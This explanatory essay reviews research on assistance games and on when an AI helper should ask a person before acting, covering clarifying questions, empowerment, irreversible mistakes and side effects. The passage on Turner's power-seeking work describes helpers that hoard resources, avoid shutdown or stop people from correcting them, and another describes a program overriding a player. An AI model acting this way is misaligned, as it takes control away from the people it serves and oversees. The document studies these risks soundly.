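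A helper can also estimate the value of information directly. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) built a robot that can ask a person mid-task to choose between two possible actions. The robot asks its most valuable question whenever the estimated value exceeds a threshold. They tested it in a driving simulation, where the person's preferences could involve lanes, speed, acceleration and following distance. It scored higher and asked fewer questions than robots that asked at random or whenever they were uncertain how good their best action was.

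The robot estimates a question's value using two simplifying assumptions. It assumes that it won't ask anything else, which leads it to underestimate how well it will do. It also values each action as if it will know the person's preferences from then on, which leads it to overestimate. Myers and colleagues argue that these errors partly cancel out, because the robot can usually ask later, when its uncertainty starts to matter.

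### Whom to ask, and when

Some people give better answers than others. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, which they revised in 2026, built this into a model called the hidden-utility bandit. It has three parts:

- items, each with a value that the helper can't see;
- arms, each of which produces items with fixed probabilities that the helper doesn't know;
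- teachers, who share the same preferences but differ in how reliably they report them (β) and how much it costs to ask them.

Each turn, the helper either pulls an arm or asks a teacher. If it pulls an arm, it sees which item comes out but not what the item is worth. If it asks, the teacher compares two randomly chosen items, and the person gets no help that turn.

One of their examples is a program that recommends conferences to a student. Papers on applications are worth 8 to her, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference publishes 80% applications and 20% theory, for an average of 6.6. Another publishes 20% applications and 80% benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If applications were worth 6 instead of 8, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The program therefore has to find out how much more she values applications than benchmarks,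 not just that she prefers them.

An unreliable teacher can be more useful than a reliable one for learning how much better one item is than another. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) showed that a teacher's mistakes reveal how close two items are in value. A reliable teacher (β = 50) picks the better item almost every time, whether it is better by 0.2 or by 2. An unreliable teacher (β = 1) picks it 55% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so the helper can estimate the difference by asking repeatedly. But the helper must know how error-prone the teacher is, and it may need to ask many questions.

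Freedman and colleagues' method, active teacher selection, treats the whole problem as a POMDP. The helper has a belief about what the items are worth and what the arms produce. Before each turn, it runs a planner called POMCPOW, which draws possible values from this belief and simulates the results of different sequences of questions and arm pulls. Where a simulation stops, the planner estimates the remaining reward as if the helper will keep pulling whichever arm then looks best. With enough simulations, the planner's choice approaches the best one given the helper's belief.

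The experiment covered 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. For comparison, other programs spent the first 50, 100 or 200 steps choosing at random between recommending a conference and asking a professor, then settled on the conference that looked best. Active selection earned the highest discounted reward and estimated the papers' values most accurately. It found the best conference about as often as the programs that spent 100 or 200 steps learning, while asking fewer questions early on.

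Freedman and colleagues regard this as evidence that a helper should choose when to ask instead of following a schedule. But the program that chose when to ask could also consult any of three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, while the scheduled programs could consult only the one with 0.01. When comparing papers worth 8 and 1, that professor picks the better one only 52% of the time. In another test, the program could still choose when to ask but got a random professor each time, and it usually failed to find the best conference. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from choosing whom to ask rather than when.

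Active selection also spread its questions over the whole run, whereas Schur and colleagues proved that a helper can ask all its questions first. The results are compatible because the helper in the hidden-utility bandit learns what an arm produces by pulling it. The helper may discover only after several recommendations that the choice depends on how applications compare with benchmarks.

Freedman and colleagues then applied the model to a simulated trial of COVID-19 vaccines. The arms were vaccine A, vaccine B and no vaccine, and the items were the patients' symptoms. The teachers were a symptom survey costing about $1.20, an antigen test at $42 and a more accurate laboratory test at $62. Vaccine A was worth 7.5 per patient on average, vaccine B 5.75 and no vaccine 5.0.

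A program that chose among the three vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more than active selection, but it never found out which vaccine was best. Active selection identified vaccine A as the best with few tests. The programs with fixed learning periods also identified it, but spent much more on testing.

The tests may still have been worthwhile, even though the random program averages only about 6.1 per patient and giving everyone vaccine A would yield 7.5. The reward was discounted, so early patients counted most, and it left out anyone vaccinated after the trial. A helper that maximises such a total may learn too little because the total leaves out the people who would benefit from what it learns.

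### When the person and helper both learn

In these models the person answers questions in a fixed way, but in the assistance game that Ananthakrishnan and Bedaywi studied, she can adapt to the helper and her preference can change every round. They use the term "assistance regret" for the shortfall from the best pair of policies in hindsight.

The fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) in Ananthakrishnan and Bedaywi's guarantee comes from diminishing returns. They showed how to build a good pair of policies from parts, each of which adds less the more parts there already are. No efficient method can guarantee more than that fraction of the best result unless RP ≠ NP, a widely held conjecture about computation, is false.

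The rest of the shortfall, which grows roughly as T^(3/4), comes from coordination. The person's algorithm works out a plan for both players but can carry out only her half. The helper has to discover the other half by trial and error, and has to do so again each time the plan changes. She should therefore change what her actions mean as rarely as possible, and the helper should adapt quickly when she does.

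If the person and the helper agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of her actions to policies for the helper, the shortfall over T rounds grows only as √T. Halving the average shortfall per round then takes four times as many rounds instead of sixteen. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

These guarantees depend on the helper seeing the reward after every round, though not the preference that produced it. This makes its problem closer to the bandit with visible payoffs than to the assistive bandit, where it sees only the person's choices. A helper that files papers overnight and gets no feedback couldn't use these algorithms. The method also requires the person to recalculate a joint plan from all her past preferences, which a program in her place could do but few people would.

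### When a mistake can't be undone

All of these rates measure total loss, and a helper with a low average loss can still make an occasional disastrous mistake. A helper with a one in a thousand chance each day of shredding something irreplaceable has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand days.

Trial and error can't solve this problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. A helper that tries one may learn which is which too late to use the knowledge, so it needs someone who already knows which action is safe.

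Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, considered an agent that can hand over any decision to an advisor. The agent has a list of hypotheses about the world and how the advisor behaves in it. At intervals it draws one hypothesis, as in Thompson sampling, and plans as if it were true. It acts by itself only if the advisor might have taken the same action under every hypothesis that remains plausible. Otherwise it lets the advisor act and learns from what the advisor does. Kosoy proved that the number of handovers is limited and that the agent's regret grows at most as n^(3/4) over n rounds.

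In an earlier version, only the advisor saw the reward, and regret grew as n^(2/3). Regret grows more slowly there than in the 2017 version, even though the agent sees less, because the earlier version assumes a much better advisor, who is more likely to take the best action than any other action. In the 2017 version, the agent sees the reward, and the advisor only has to avoid catastrophic actions and have some chance of taking a nearly optimal one. Kosoy acknowledged that even this weaker assumption is unrealistic for human advisors. The assumption also rules out using the agent to prevent catastrophes that people couldn't already avoid on their own.

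*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a helper that never sees any payoff and can only ask a mentor what to do in the present situation. The paper measures success by the probability of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe, which is the product of the probabilities for each round.

Their first result is that a helper that asks about an ever smaller share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some situations, even though the mentor would have been perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups and makes the right action in each group independent of the others. The helper can't ask about most of the groups, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over enough rounds these risks add up to near certainty.

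The helper can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the helper could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, and if the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations. For example, if the mentor says that a supermarket receipt can go in the shredder, shredding another supermarket receipt should be nearly as safe. The helper follows its best estimate of the mentor's policy and occasionally asks at random to improve that estimate. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has never taken in a similar enough situation. Plaut and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, the helper's risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's own and the share of decisions on which it has to ask both fall to zero as T grows.

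The share of decisions that need a question may fall extremely slowly. Under the guarantee, the number of questions can grow roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the length of the job and n is how many numbers describe a situation. To halve that share, the job has to be 64 times as long when n = 1 and about four trillion times as long when n = 10. A helper might do better in practice, but the proof doesn't show that it would become independent within the length of any real job.

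The 2025 paper extends the result to a helper that also has to do its job well. It measures regret by comparing the helper's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so a helper that causes a disaster is still penalized even if it does its best afterward. Both the helper's average regret and its rate of asking fall to zero, even with infinitely many possible situations. But this guarantees only that the helper does nearly as well as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues note that a 2019 paper by Kosoy showed how an agent can outperform an imperfect advisor, provided that the advisor takes only safe actions and sometimes the best one. That result requires finitely many situations and hypotheses about the world.

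None of these methods protects a person whose mentor makes catastrophic mistakes. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no one can supervise a high-stakes application with near-perfect safety, it may be better not to build it.

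## What useful work can a helper do before it knows what is wanted?

Most jobs include some work that is useful whatever the person wants. Someone tidying a stranger's desk can wipe up spilled coffee before finding out what the piles of paper are for. Models in which a helper spends every turn either helping or asking a question leave this out. A helper that starts with the work it is sure of may lose very little by waiting to learn what else the person wants.

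### One plan instead of two stages

Shah and colleagues made this argument in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), and Shah explained it in a 2022 interview on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. They compared two ways to build a helper. In the first, reward learning, one part of the helper works out what the person wants and passes its conclusion to another part, which acts to earn the highest expected reward. That conclusion can be a probability for each of several reward functions. In the second, assistance, a single policy both learns and acts, as in the assistance game.

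Shah's example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office, where the robot can't talk to her, and it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. However, all three pies have the same crust. A robot with a single policy can therefore plan to:

1. make the crust;
2. wait for Alice to get home;
3. ask her which filling she wants;
4. add that filling.

Suppose the crust takes half an hour, the filling and baking take an hour, and Alice gets home at six. If the robot makes the crust before she arrives and then asks which filling she wants, the right pie will be ready at seven. If it waited for her answer before starting the crust, she would eat at half past seven. If it chose a filling itself, the pie could be ready when she walked in, but with three equally likely fillings it would probably be the wrong one. The robot holds back only at the filling, because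 that is the first step that depends on which pie she wants.

A helper that learns and acts in separate stages can't make this plan. It can't bake while it is still learning, and once it starts acting it doesn't expect any more answers. Shah said that alternating between the two, with perhaps ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, doesn't work either, because the two parts still don't communicate. The acting part could finish the crust and, expecting no answer, fill it with apple straight away.

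Planning also shows the helper which questions it can skip. Shah imagined a household robot that tries to learn all of Alice's preferences before it does anything. It asks when she likes to have dinner, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. A robot with a single policy would not ask the last question until the aliens were on their way, because the answer would be useless before then.

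The same robot can also learn while it works, like the helper in Fern and colleagues' kitchen game. In another of Shah's examples, the robot puts dirty dishes in the dishwasher until it sees the person collecting ingredients for a pie, then fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A robot that learned only from complete demonstrations could not help until the next time the person baked.

The main drawback is that solving an assistance POMDP takes a lot of computation. Shah acknowledged that the argument describes what an ideal helper would do and doesn't explain how to build one. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the few programs that solved assistance games before the Minecraft program could handle only about ten possible sets of preferences.

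### A wish that arrives later

The pie robot can ask its question as soon as Alice gets home. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, studied a helper that can't ask and doesn't know how long it will have to wait. In their delayed specification game, the helper starts with a probability for each reward function the person might have. At a random time, the person tells it the true one. Until then, the helper learns nothing about which one is true and can't affect when the person will tell it. Their examples include an Uber driver with no passenger, who drives to a place near many likely customers, and an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders.

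Once the helper knows R, it simply does the best it can. The difficult part is the policy π that it follows beforehand. Turner and colleagues proved that the expected total reward splits into two terms, which (apart from a scaling factor) are

E[ Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) ] + E[ γᵗ V̄(sₜ) ]

The sum runs over the steps before t, and both expectations assume that the helper follows π until then. R̄(s) is the reward in state s, averaged over everything the person might want. V̄(s) is the most reward the helper could get from s onwards under each possible R, averaged over those R. The first term measures how useful the helper is while it waits, and the second measures how well placed it is to help once she says what she wants. A state from which it can serve any of five wishes has a high V̄, even though she will express only one of them. Shredding her letters would lower V̄, so the second term includes the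 option value of keeping them.

Suppose she is equally likely to speak at every step, with probability p. The helper can then treat the waiting period as an ordinary planning problem with nothing hidden. It acts as if each state were worth

(1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄(s)

and discounts each later step by (1 − p)γ instead of γ. Such problems are much easier to solve than a POMDP, at least once the helper has calculated V̄.

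For example, suppose a helper is waiting for its employer to arrive and tell it what she needs, and the chance that she arrives in any given minute is p. It can unpack boxes in the storeroom, which is worth 1 a minute whatever she wants, or stand by her desk, which is worth nothing in itself. Walking between them takes a minute. When she arrives, the helper can go on to earn 20 on average if it is at the desk, but only 15 if it is in the storeroom. The storeroom is therefore worth (1 − p) + 15p per minute and the desk 20p. The helper should unpack boxes if p is below one sixth, so that it expects to wait more than six minutes. If it expects a shorter wait, it should stand by the desk.

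Under the formula, what the helper had planned to do before she speaks makes no difference if she speaks at once. If she will probably never speak, the best the helper can do is maximise R̄, acting on its present beliefs as if it would learn nothing more.

Turner and colleagues used the game to evaluate a method called attainable utility preservation. It gives a program its usual reward minus a penalty for any action that changes how well it could pursue a set of random goals, compared with doing nothing. They tested it in two small grid worlds. In one, the program could push a crate into a corner and be unable to get it out. In the other, it could bump into a person who was pacing. After ten steps, they switched to a goal the program hadn't seen and calculated how well it could do from there.

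Across 1,000 random goals, the program with the penalty beat an ordinary one 78% of the time in the crate world, but only 49% in the other. Turner and colleagues weren't sure why the results differed. When the new goal was to reach the target without the side effect, as the designers had intended, the penalty improved the score by 472 and 495 points in the two worlds. When the new goal was the exact opposite, the penalty lowered the score by only 2 and 20 points. The program kept its options open only by leaving things alone, and neither world offered it any preparatory work comparable to making a crust.

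### The costs of being ready

Preparation can go to waste. Suppose a ready crust is worth 3 to Alice if she wants pie, but making it wastes ingredients worth 2 if she has already eaten. The robot should make the crust only if the chance that she wants pie is above 40%. In Turner and colleagues' formula, the wasted ingredients reduce the first term.

Preparation can also use up something the robot would need to fulfil a different wish. If the crust takes the last of the butter and Alice comes home wanting a grilled cheese sandwich, the robot has made itself less able to help her. This loss reduces the second term only if the robot had considered that she might want a sandwich. A robot that considers only pies will overrate the crust, because it assumes that work useful for every pie is useful for anything Alice might want. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities of the different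 wishes are hard to specify.

A helper that values readiness may also take more than it needs. An office helper could meet more requests if it held all the spare keys, booked every meeting room and kept the toner in its own cupboard. Each of these would raise V̄, even if its employer never needed most of them. V̄ reflects the inconvenience to the employer's colleagues only if the reward functions include it.

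*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves more generally that, in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown. An agent can pursue almost any goal better if it is still running and has resources. A helper preparing for many possible goals therefore has a similar incentive to hoard resources.

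Turner and colleagues warn that such a helper might even stop people from correcting it, or wander so far off that people can't easily reach it. Their game rules out both dangers by assuming that the person's message always gets through, at a time the helper can't influence.

### Giving the person more control

A helper has less reason to hoard if it tries to increase the person's options instead of its own. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, whose title stands for "assistance via empowerment", built helpers that do this without trying to find out what the person wants. Empowerment measures how much someone's actions can affect what happens. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between her next T actions and the state they lead to:

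Empowerment(s) = max I(A₁, …, A_T ; S_T | s)

The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states she can reach.

In one illustration, a robot controls four doors around a person. Door A is too small for her, and door D leads to the same place as door C. When all the doors are closed, she can only stay where she is, so her empowerment is zero. Opening B and C gives her three places she can be, which raises her empowerment to log₂3, or 1.58 bits. Opening A and D as well would not increase it further. A robot that tried to infer her goal might open only B when she wanted to go through C.

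Empowerment differs from the ability that Turner and colleagues measure. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support people's agency, describes that ability as being able to optimise reward under many possible objectives. Empowerment doesn't involve objectives, so being able to reach a useless place raises a person's empowerment as much as being able to reach a useful one.

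Du and colleagues compared the two approaches to helping in a simulation. Heavy blocks trapped a person in the corner or the centre of a grid, and a robot could move them. The person always headed for her goal, which only one version of the robot knew. The table shows how often she reached it and, for the runs in which she did, how many steps it took.

| How the robot chose its actions | Person in the corner | Person in the centre |
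|---|---|---|
| It knew her goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.9 steps |
| It inferred her goal from two candidates | 100%, 4.4 steps | 100%, 2.6 steps |
| It did the same, but neither candidate was right | 92%, 4.5 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| It inferred her goal from every space on the grid | 90%, 4.4 steps | 50%, 2.3 steps |
| It increased her empowerment | 100%, 5.2 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

Inference was faster when the robot had a short list that included the right goal. Otherwise, it sometimes put a block on top of her goal. She then stood next to the block and waited, so the robot got no new evidence and both stayed stuck. With a better model of her, the robot might have treated the waiting as a clue. Du and colleagues suggest combining the methods, since a robot that switched to empowerment when they got stuck would move the block away.

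Du and colleagues also tested the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A program shared the controls but couldn't see where the site was. Participants landed successfully 17% of the time when the program had been trained with rewards only for successful landings, and 33% of the time when its training had also included a small bonus for keeping the craft controllable. The bonus was a rough stand-in for empowerment, based on how widely the craft's final position varied across ten random simulations. The program with the bonus slowed and steadied the craft but reduced the player's control over sideways movement somewhat. Because both versions were rewarded for landing, the study doesn't show how well people would do with a helper that pursued empowerment alone. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the program tended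 to override the player and hover.

### Larger kitchens

The rough measure doesn't work well in more complicated settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) reports that in grids with more blocks, a helper using it did worse than one acting at random. The paper instead proposes effective empowerment, the mutual information between what a person does now and the states she later reaches, given how she and the helper actually behave. Unlike Du and colleagues' definition, which counts everything she could bring about, effective empowerment counts only the influence she has through her usual behavior.

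The paper also proves a link between control and reward. Over a long enough horizon, the average reward of a noisily rational person is at least e/β times the square root of her effective empowerment. The proof assumes that she can reach every state and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all of them. Real goals are much more concentrated. For example, hardly anyone wants their papers in a random order. The guarantee also applies only to the average over possible goals, so a particular person could gain control and still get less of what she wants.

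The researchers tested their method in the cooking game Overcooked, with a partner that imitated human players. The table shows the average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

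Effective empowerment scored highest in all three settings, though no real people took part. The helper that inferred the reward was also a weak baseline, since it did no better than a random helper in the ring and much worse in the cramped room.

In one recorded episode, the helper waited until its partner had put an onion in an empty pot, then added another onion to the same pot. It ignored a second pot that was already nearly full, because following the partner's lead gave the partner's actions more effect. Someone who just wanted soup might have preferred the helper to finish filling the second pot.

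### When more control is not wanted

People often give up options on purpose. The paper on effective empowerment gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer choices about where to go on vacation. A helper that only tried to keep the family's options open would discourage them from having children. The helper that hovers above the landing site makes a similar mistake, because landing ends the player's control of the craft.

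Some people would also rather have the result than the means to produce it. In an example from Du and colleagues, a robot could help a person get down a hallway full of heavy objects by clearing a path or by carrying her to the other end. They accept that either could be right, depending on the situation. A helper that maximised Alice's empowerment might stock the kitchen with every kind of fruit when she had hoped to come home to a finished pie.

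Giving one person more control can take it away from someone else. For example, a robot might clear one person's hallway by pushing everything into a neighbour's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures this harm as the influence a bystander loses because of what the helper has learned to do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that an AI system should instead pursue a fair total of everyone's power to achieve whatever goals they might have. The system wouldn't try to learn people's actual goals, because these change and behaviour may not reveal them. But it would still need a model of how people with a given goal behave, so it could misjudge them.

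### Writing the predictable part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to language models that help people write software. Its assistant writes the routine parts of the code and leaves the important design decisions to the programmer. The researchers build its training examples from code that people have written. From each starting point in that code, they keep the longest continuation whose total probability, as estimated by a language model, stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the example stops after the first three. Their combined probability is 0.77, and adding the fourth would lower it to 0.31.

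This resembles making the crust and stopping at the filling, except that the assistant leaves the next step to the programmer instead of asking what she wants. It relies on what people usually write, which may not suit someone with an unusual design in mind. The threshold also doesn't account for the stakes, even though a command that deletes a folder can be as predictable as one that prints a heading. Dong and colleagues found the same fault in rules for when to ask.

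## When should a language-model assistant ask before it acts?

When a coding assistant reaches a step it can't predict, it can stop and leave that step to the programmer, or it can ask her what she wants. Most language-model assistants have to decide whether to ask, because people leave a lot out of their requests. Someone who types "book a flight to London" hasn't mentioned her budget, when she wants to leave or whether she minds changing planes. The assistant can guess or ask, and software designers were comparing those options long before language models could hold a conversation.

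### Act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to see her calendar or schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether to do so, or do nothing.

Horvitz's rule gives each option two values, one for the case where she wants the service and one for the case where she doesn't. The program then picks the option with the highest expected value. The values might be:

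| Option | She wants the calendar | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Open it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the calendar opened, then on average opening it is worth p, asking is worth 0.8, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.8p. LookOut should therefore do nothing when p is below 25%, ask when p is between 25% and 80%, and open the calendar when p is above 80%. If LookOut couldn't ask, it should open the calendar whenever p is above 56%.

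These thresholds depend on the situation. If an unnecessary question were worth only 0.5, perhaps because it broke her concentration, LookOut should ask only when p was between about 45% and 71%. Horvitz also points out that doing nothing is worse when a person who wants the service is in a hurry, so the program should then act at a lower probability. People could set the values or the thresholds themselves.

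LookOut could also do part of the job. If it couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week without asking, which saved the person a few clicks.

The rule can be applied only if someone assigns a number to the value of asking. That is manageable for one yes-or-no question about a calendar, but with an open-ended request, the assistant also has to work out what it could ask and how much each possible answer would improve its help.

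### Why models answer too soon

Language models often don't ask when they should. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Shaikh and others showing that models do far less than people to check that they have understood, and tend to carry on as if they had.

One likely reason assistants answer when they should ask is that developers often train them on people's ratings of single replies. Suppose a request has two possible meanings and the model's best guess is right 60% of the time. A rater gives a right answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and a question 0.3, because a question doesn't help yet. Answering scores 0.6 on average, so the training favours it. If raters scored the whole conversation instead, asking would score 0.9, because the question would always lead to the right answer, with 0.1 subtracted for the trouble of replying.

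Developers can correct for this by looking further ahead. Michael Zhang and others simulated people who had different meanings in mind, then trained models to prefer the question whose answers best revealed what each person meant (described in M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*).

### Trying out a question in advance

An assistant can also look ahead during a conversation, without extra training. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that does this. REVOIR treats the conversation as an assistance game with a fixed model of the person and estimates the value of information for each question it might ask.

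One of their test questions was who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. REVOIR deals with such a question as follows:

1. A language model lists five things the person might mean.
2. It scores each of these intents from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far, then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. These weights are the assistant's belief.
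3. It drafts an answer and scores the draft against each intent. The weighted average is the value of answering now.
4. It drafts five questions. For each one, it imagines the reply that a person with each intent would give, updates its belief, drafts a new answer and scores that. The average score, minus the cost of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
5. It asks the best question if asking is worth more than answering now. After the person replies, it starts again.

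For simplicity, suppose there are only two intents, with a weight of 0.7 on the 1947 film and 0.3 on the remake. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, naming Gwenn is worth 0.7 on average. Asking which film she means leads to the right answer in both cases, so it is worth 1, or 0.9 if we subtract 0.1 for the extra exchange. Both values are higher than 0.7, so the assistant should ask.

### Two questions instead of twenty-two

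Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on a simulated household robot that prepared meals for people with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The table shows what share of these preferences each program satisfied. The fine-tuned program had trained on the familiar people, and one version of REVOIR received their preferences as examples.

| Program | Familiar people | New people | Questions per task |
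|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR beat the fine-tuned program by 13 to 15 percentage points while asking a fifth as many questions. It also beat the program that always asked by about 6 points. An ideal helper can't expect to do worse by getting more answers, so the program that asked 22 questions probably used the answers poorly.

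The rule for when to ask explains only part of REVOIR's lead, and much of the rest came from how REVOIR represented its beliefs about the person's preferences. It kept a separate probability for each preference, such as a 60% chance that the person avoids dairy. Other versions used the same rule for asking but kept a list of complete sets of preferences. Without examples, those versions satisfied 33% to 36% of preferences. An ordinary language model prompted to reason before each step did about as well, at 36% to 37%, and asked about as many questions.

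REVOIR may also have stopped asking too soon. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1, so it stopped after two because it estimated that another answer would make almost no difference. Yet a program that had all the preferences scored 7 to 10 points higher. REVOIR evaluates only one question at a time, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. It also had to ask all its questions before cooking, so it couldn't begin with work that suited everyone.

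### When the person can correct a wrong answer

In the film example, REVOIR would make a different choice if the person could correct its answer. There is a 30% chance that she meant the remake. She would then say so, and the assistant would give the right answer, worth 1 minus 0.1 for the trouble of correcting it. Answering now is therefore worth

0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97

which is more than the 0.9 from asking. If the assistant asks, she always has to reply. If it answers, she has to reply only 30% of the time.

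This calculation assumes that a wrong first answer does no harm. If the harm were more than about 0.23, asking would be better again. Giving the wrong actor's name is unlikely to do that much harm, but emailing the wrong client might. REVOIR's general model can penalize wrong actions, but this test penalized only long messages.

The test used a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. With a small language model and the most generous limit on message length, REVOIR asked an average of 5.6 clarifying questions when its first answer was final. When the person could correct that answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about equally good. A version that aimed only to reduce its uncertainty asked about nine questions whether or not the person could correct it. With the strictest limit, REVOIR still asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, but the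 total of questions and corrections rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt in this way. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, and it asked very few questions at any level above "low". The extra reasoning improved its answers only slightly and unevenly. The model seems to have used it to write a better answer to the question as asked, rather than to consider whether to ask the person what she meant.

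Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, did better than every method that asked questions by covering several meanings in one answer. Its answer about Santa listed the actors from four versions of the story. Like the bartender in the earlier experiment who recites the whole drinks list, this works when the list is short. It also helped that the scoring didn't penalise long answers. The approach doesn't work for actions such as booking a flight, because an assistant can't book four flights and let the person pick one.

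A language model played the person in all these tests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read some of the conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The readers agreed with the simulated person in 72 of 89 cases. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated person rejected, so real people may make fewer corrections than the simulation suggests.

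### When the model misjudges its own questions

REVOIR relies on one language model to list the intents, weigh them, simulate the replies and score the answers. If the model leaves the 1994 remake off its list, REVOIR will rate a question about which film the person means as worthless.

Dong and colleagues had published a simpler method in January 2026. Their assistant also compares the value of asking and acting, but it picks from prepared questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and every question has the same cost, c. They tested it on four tasks:

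- guessing which of 100 animals someone had in mind, worth 1 point;
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, worth 10 points;
- predicting which of three flights someone would choose, after seeing five of her earlier choices;
- shopping online from requests with some of the details removed.

They compared their method with assistants that either asked a fixed number of questions or kept asking until they were confident enough. They tuned those assistants separately for each task and cost. Their method needed no tuning and did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The table shows its scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the first two tasks combined.

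| Cost per question | Dong and colleagues' method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the assistant did worse than the best alternative, which never asked anything. A helper with accurate probabilities asks only when it expects to gain, so it can't expect to do worse than one that never asks. The assistant therefore probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' estimates of their own uncertainty were less accurate for diseases than for animals, although a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly identified animal.

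### Training an assistant to ask better questions

M R and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask useful questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details and had another model turn the rest into a short request. The assistant then questioned a simulated person who knew the full description but answered only what it asked. Afterward, the assistant wrote its own description for an image generator, and its reward was the share of the missing details it included. The researchers ran 32 conversations for each request and reinforced the assistant's behavior in those that recovered more details than average.

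When the assistant could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share of those details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so it had learned to ask better rather than to guess better. It was less good at deciding when to stop, which it had never practiced because it trained only with a set number of questions. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it usually asked fewer and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

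M R and colleagues also ran one of the few tests with real people, and they published their plan for the study in advance. The 76 participants each described six photographs, half to the trained model and half to the untrained one.

| Average per photograph | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |

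The images were also slightly closer to the photographs with the trained model. Its questions improved the similarity score by 0.016, compared with 0.0085 for the untrained model, on a scale where a perfect match scores 1. The trained model asked people fewer questions, but each question was about 21 words longer, and their answers were about 17 words longer.

In this study, the assistant kept asking questions until the person told it to stop or it reached the limit of 15. The results therefore show that training can improve what an assistant asks, but not that training can teach it when to ask. The participants also had the photograph in front of them throughout, whereas someone who wants a picture for a birthday card may not know what she wants until the assistant asks.

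### How people decide

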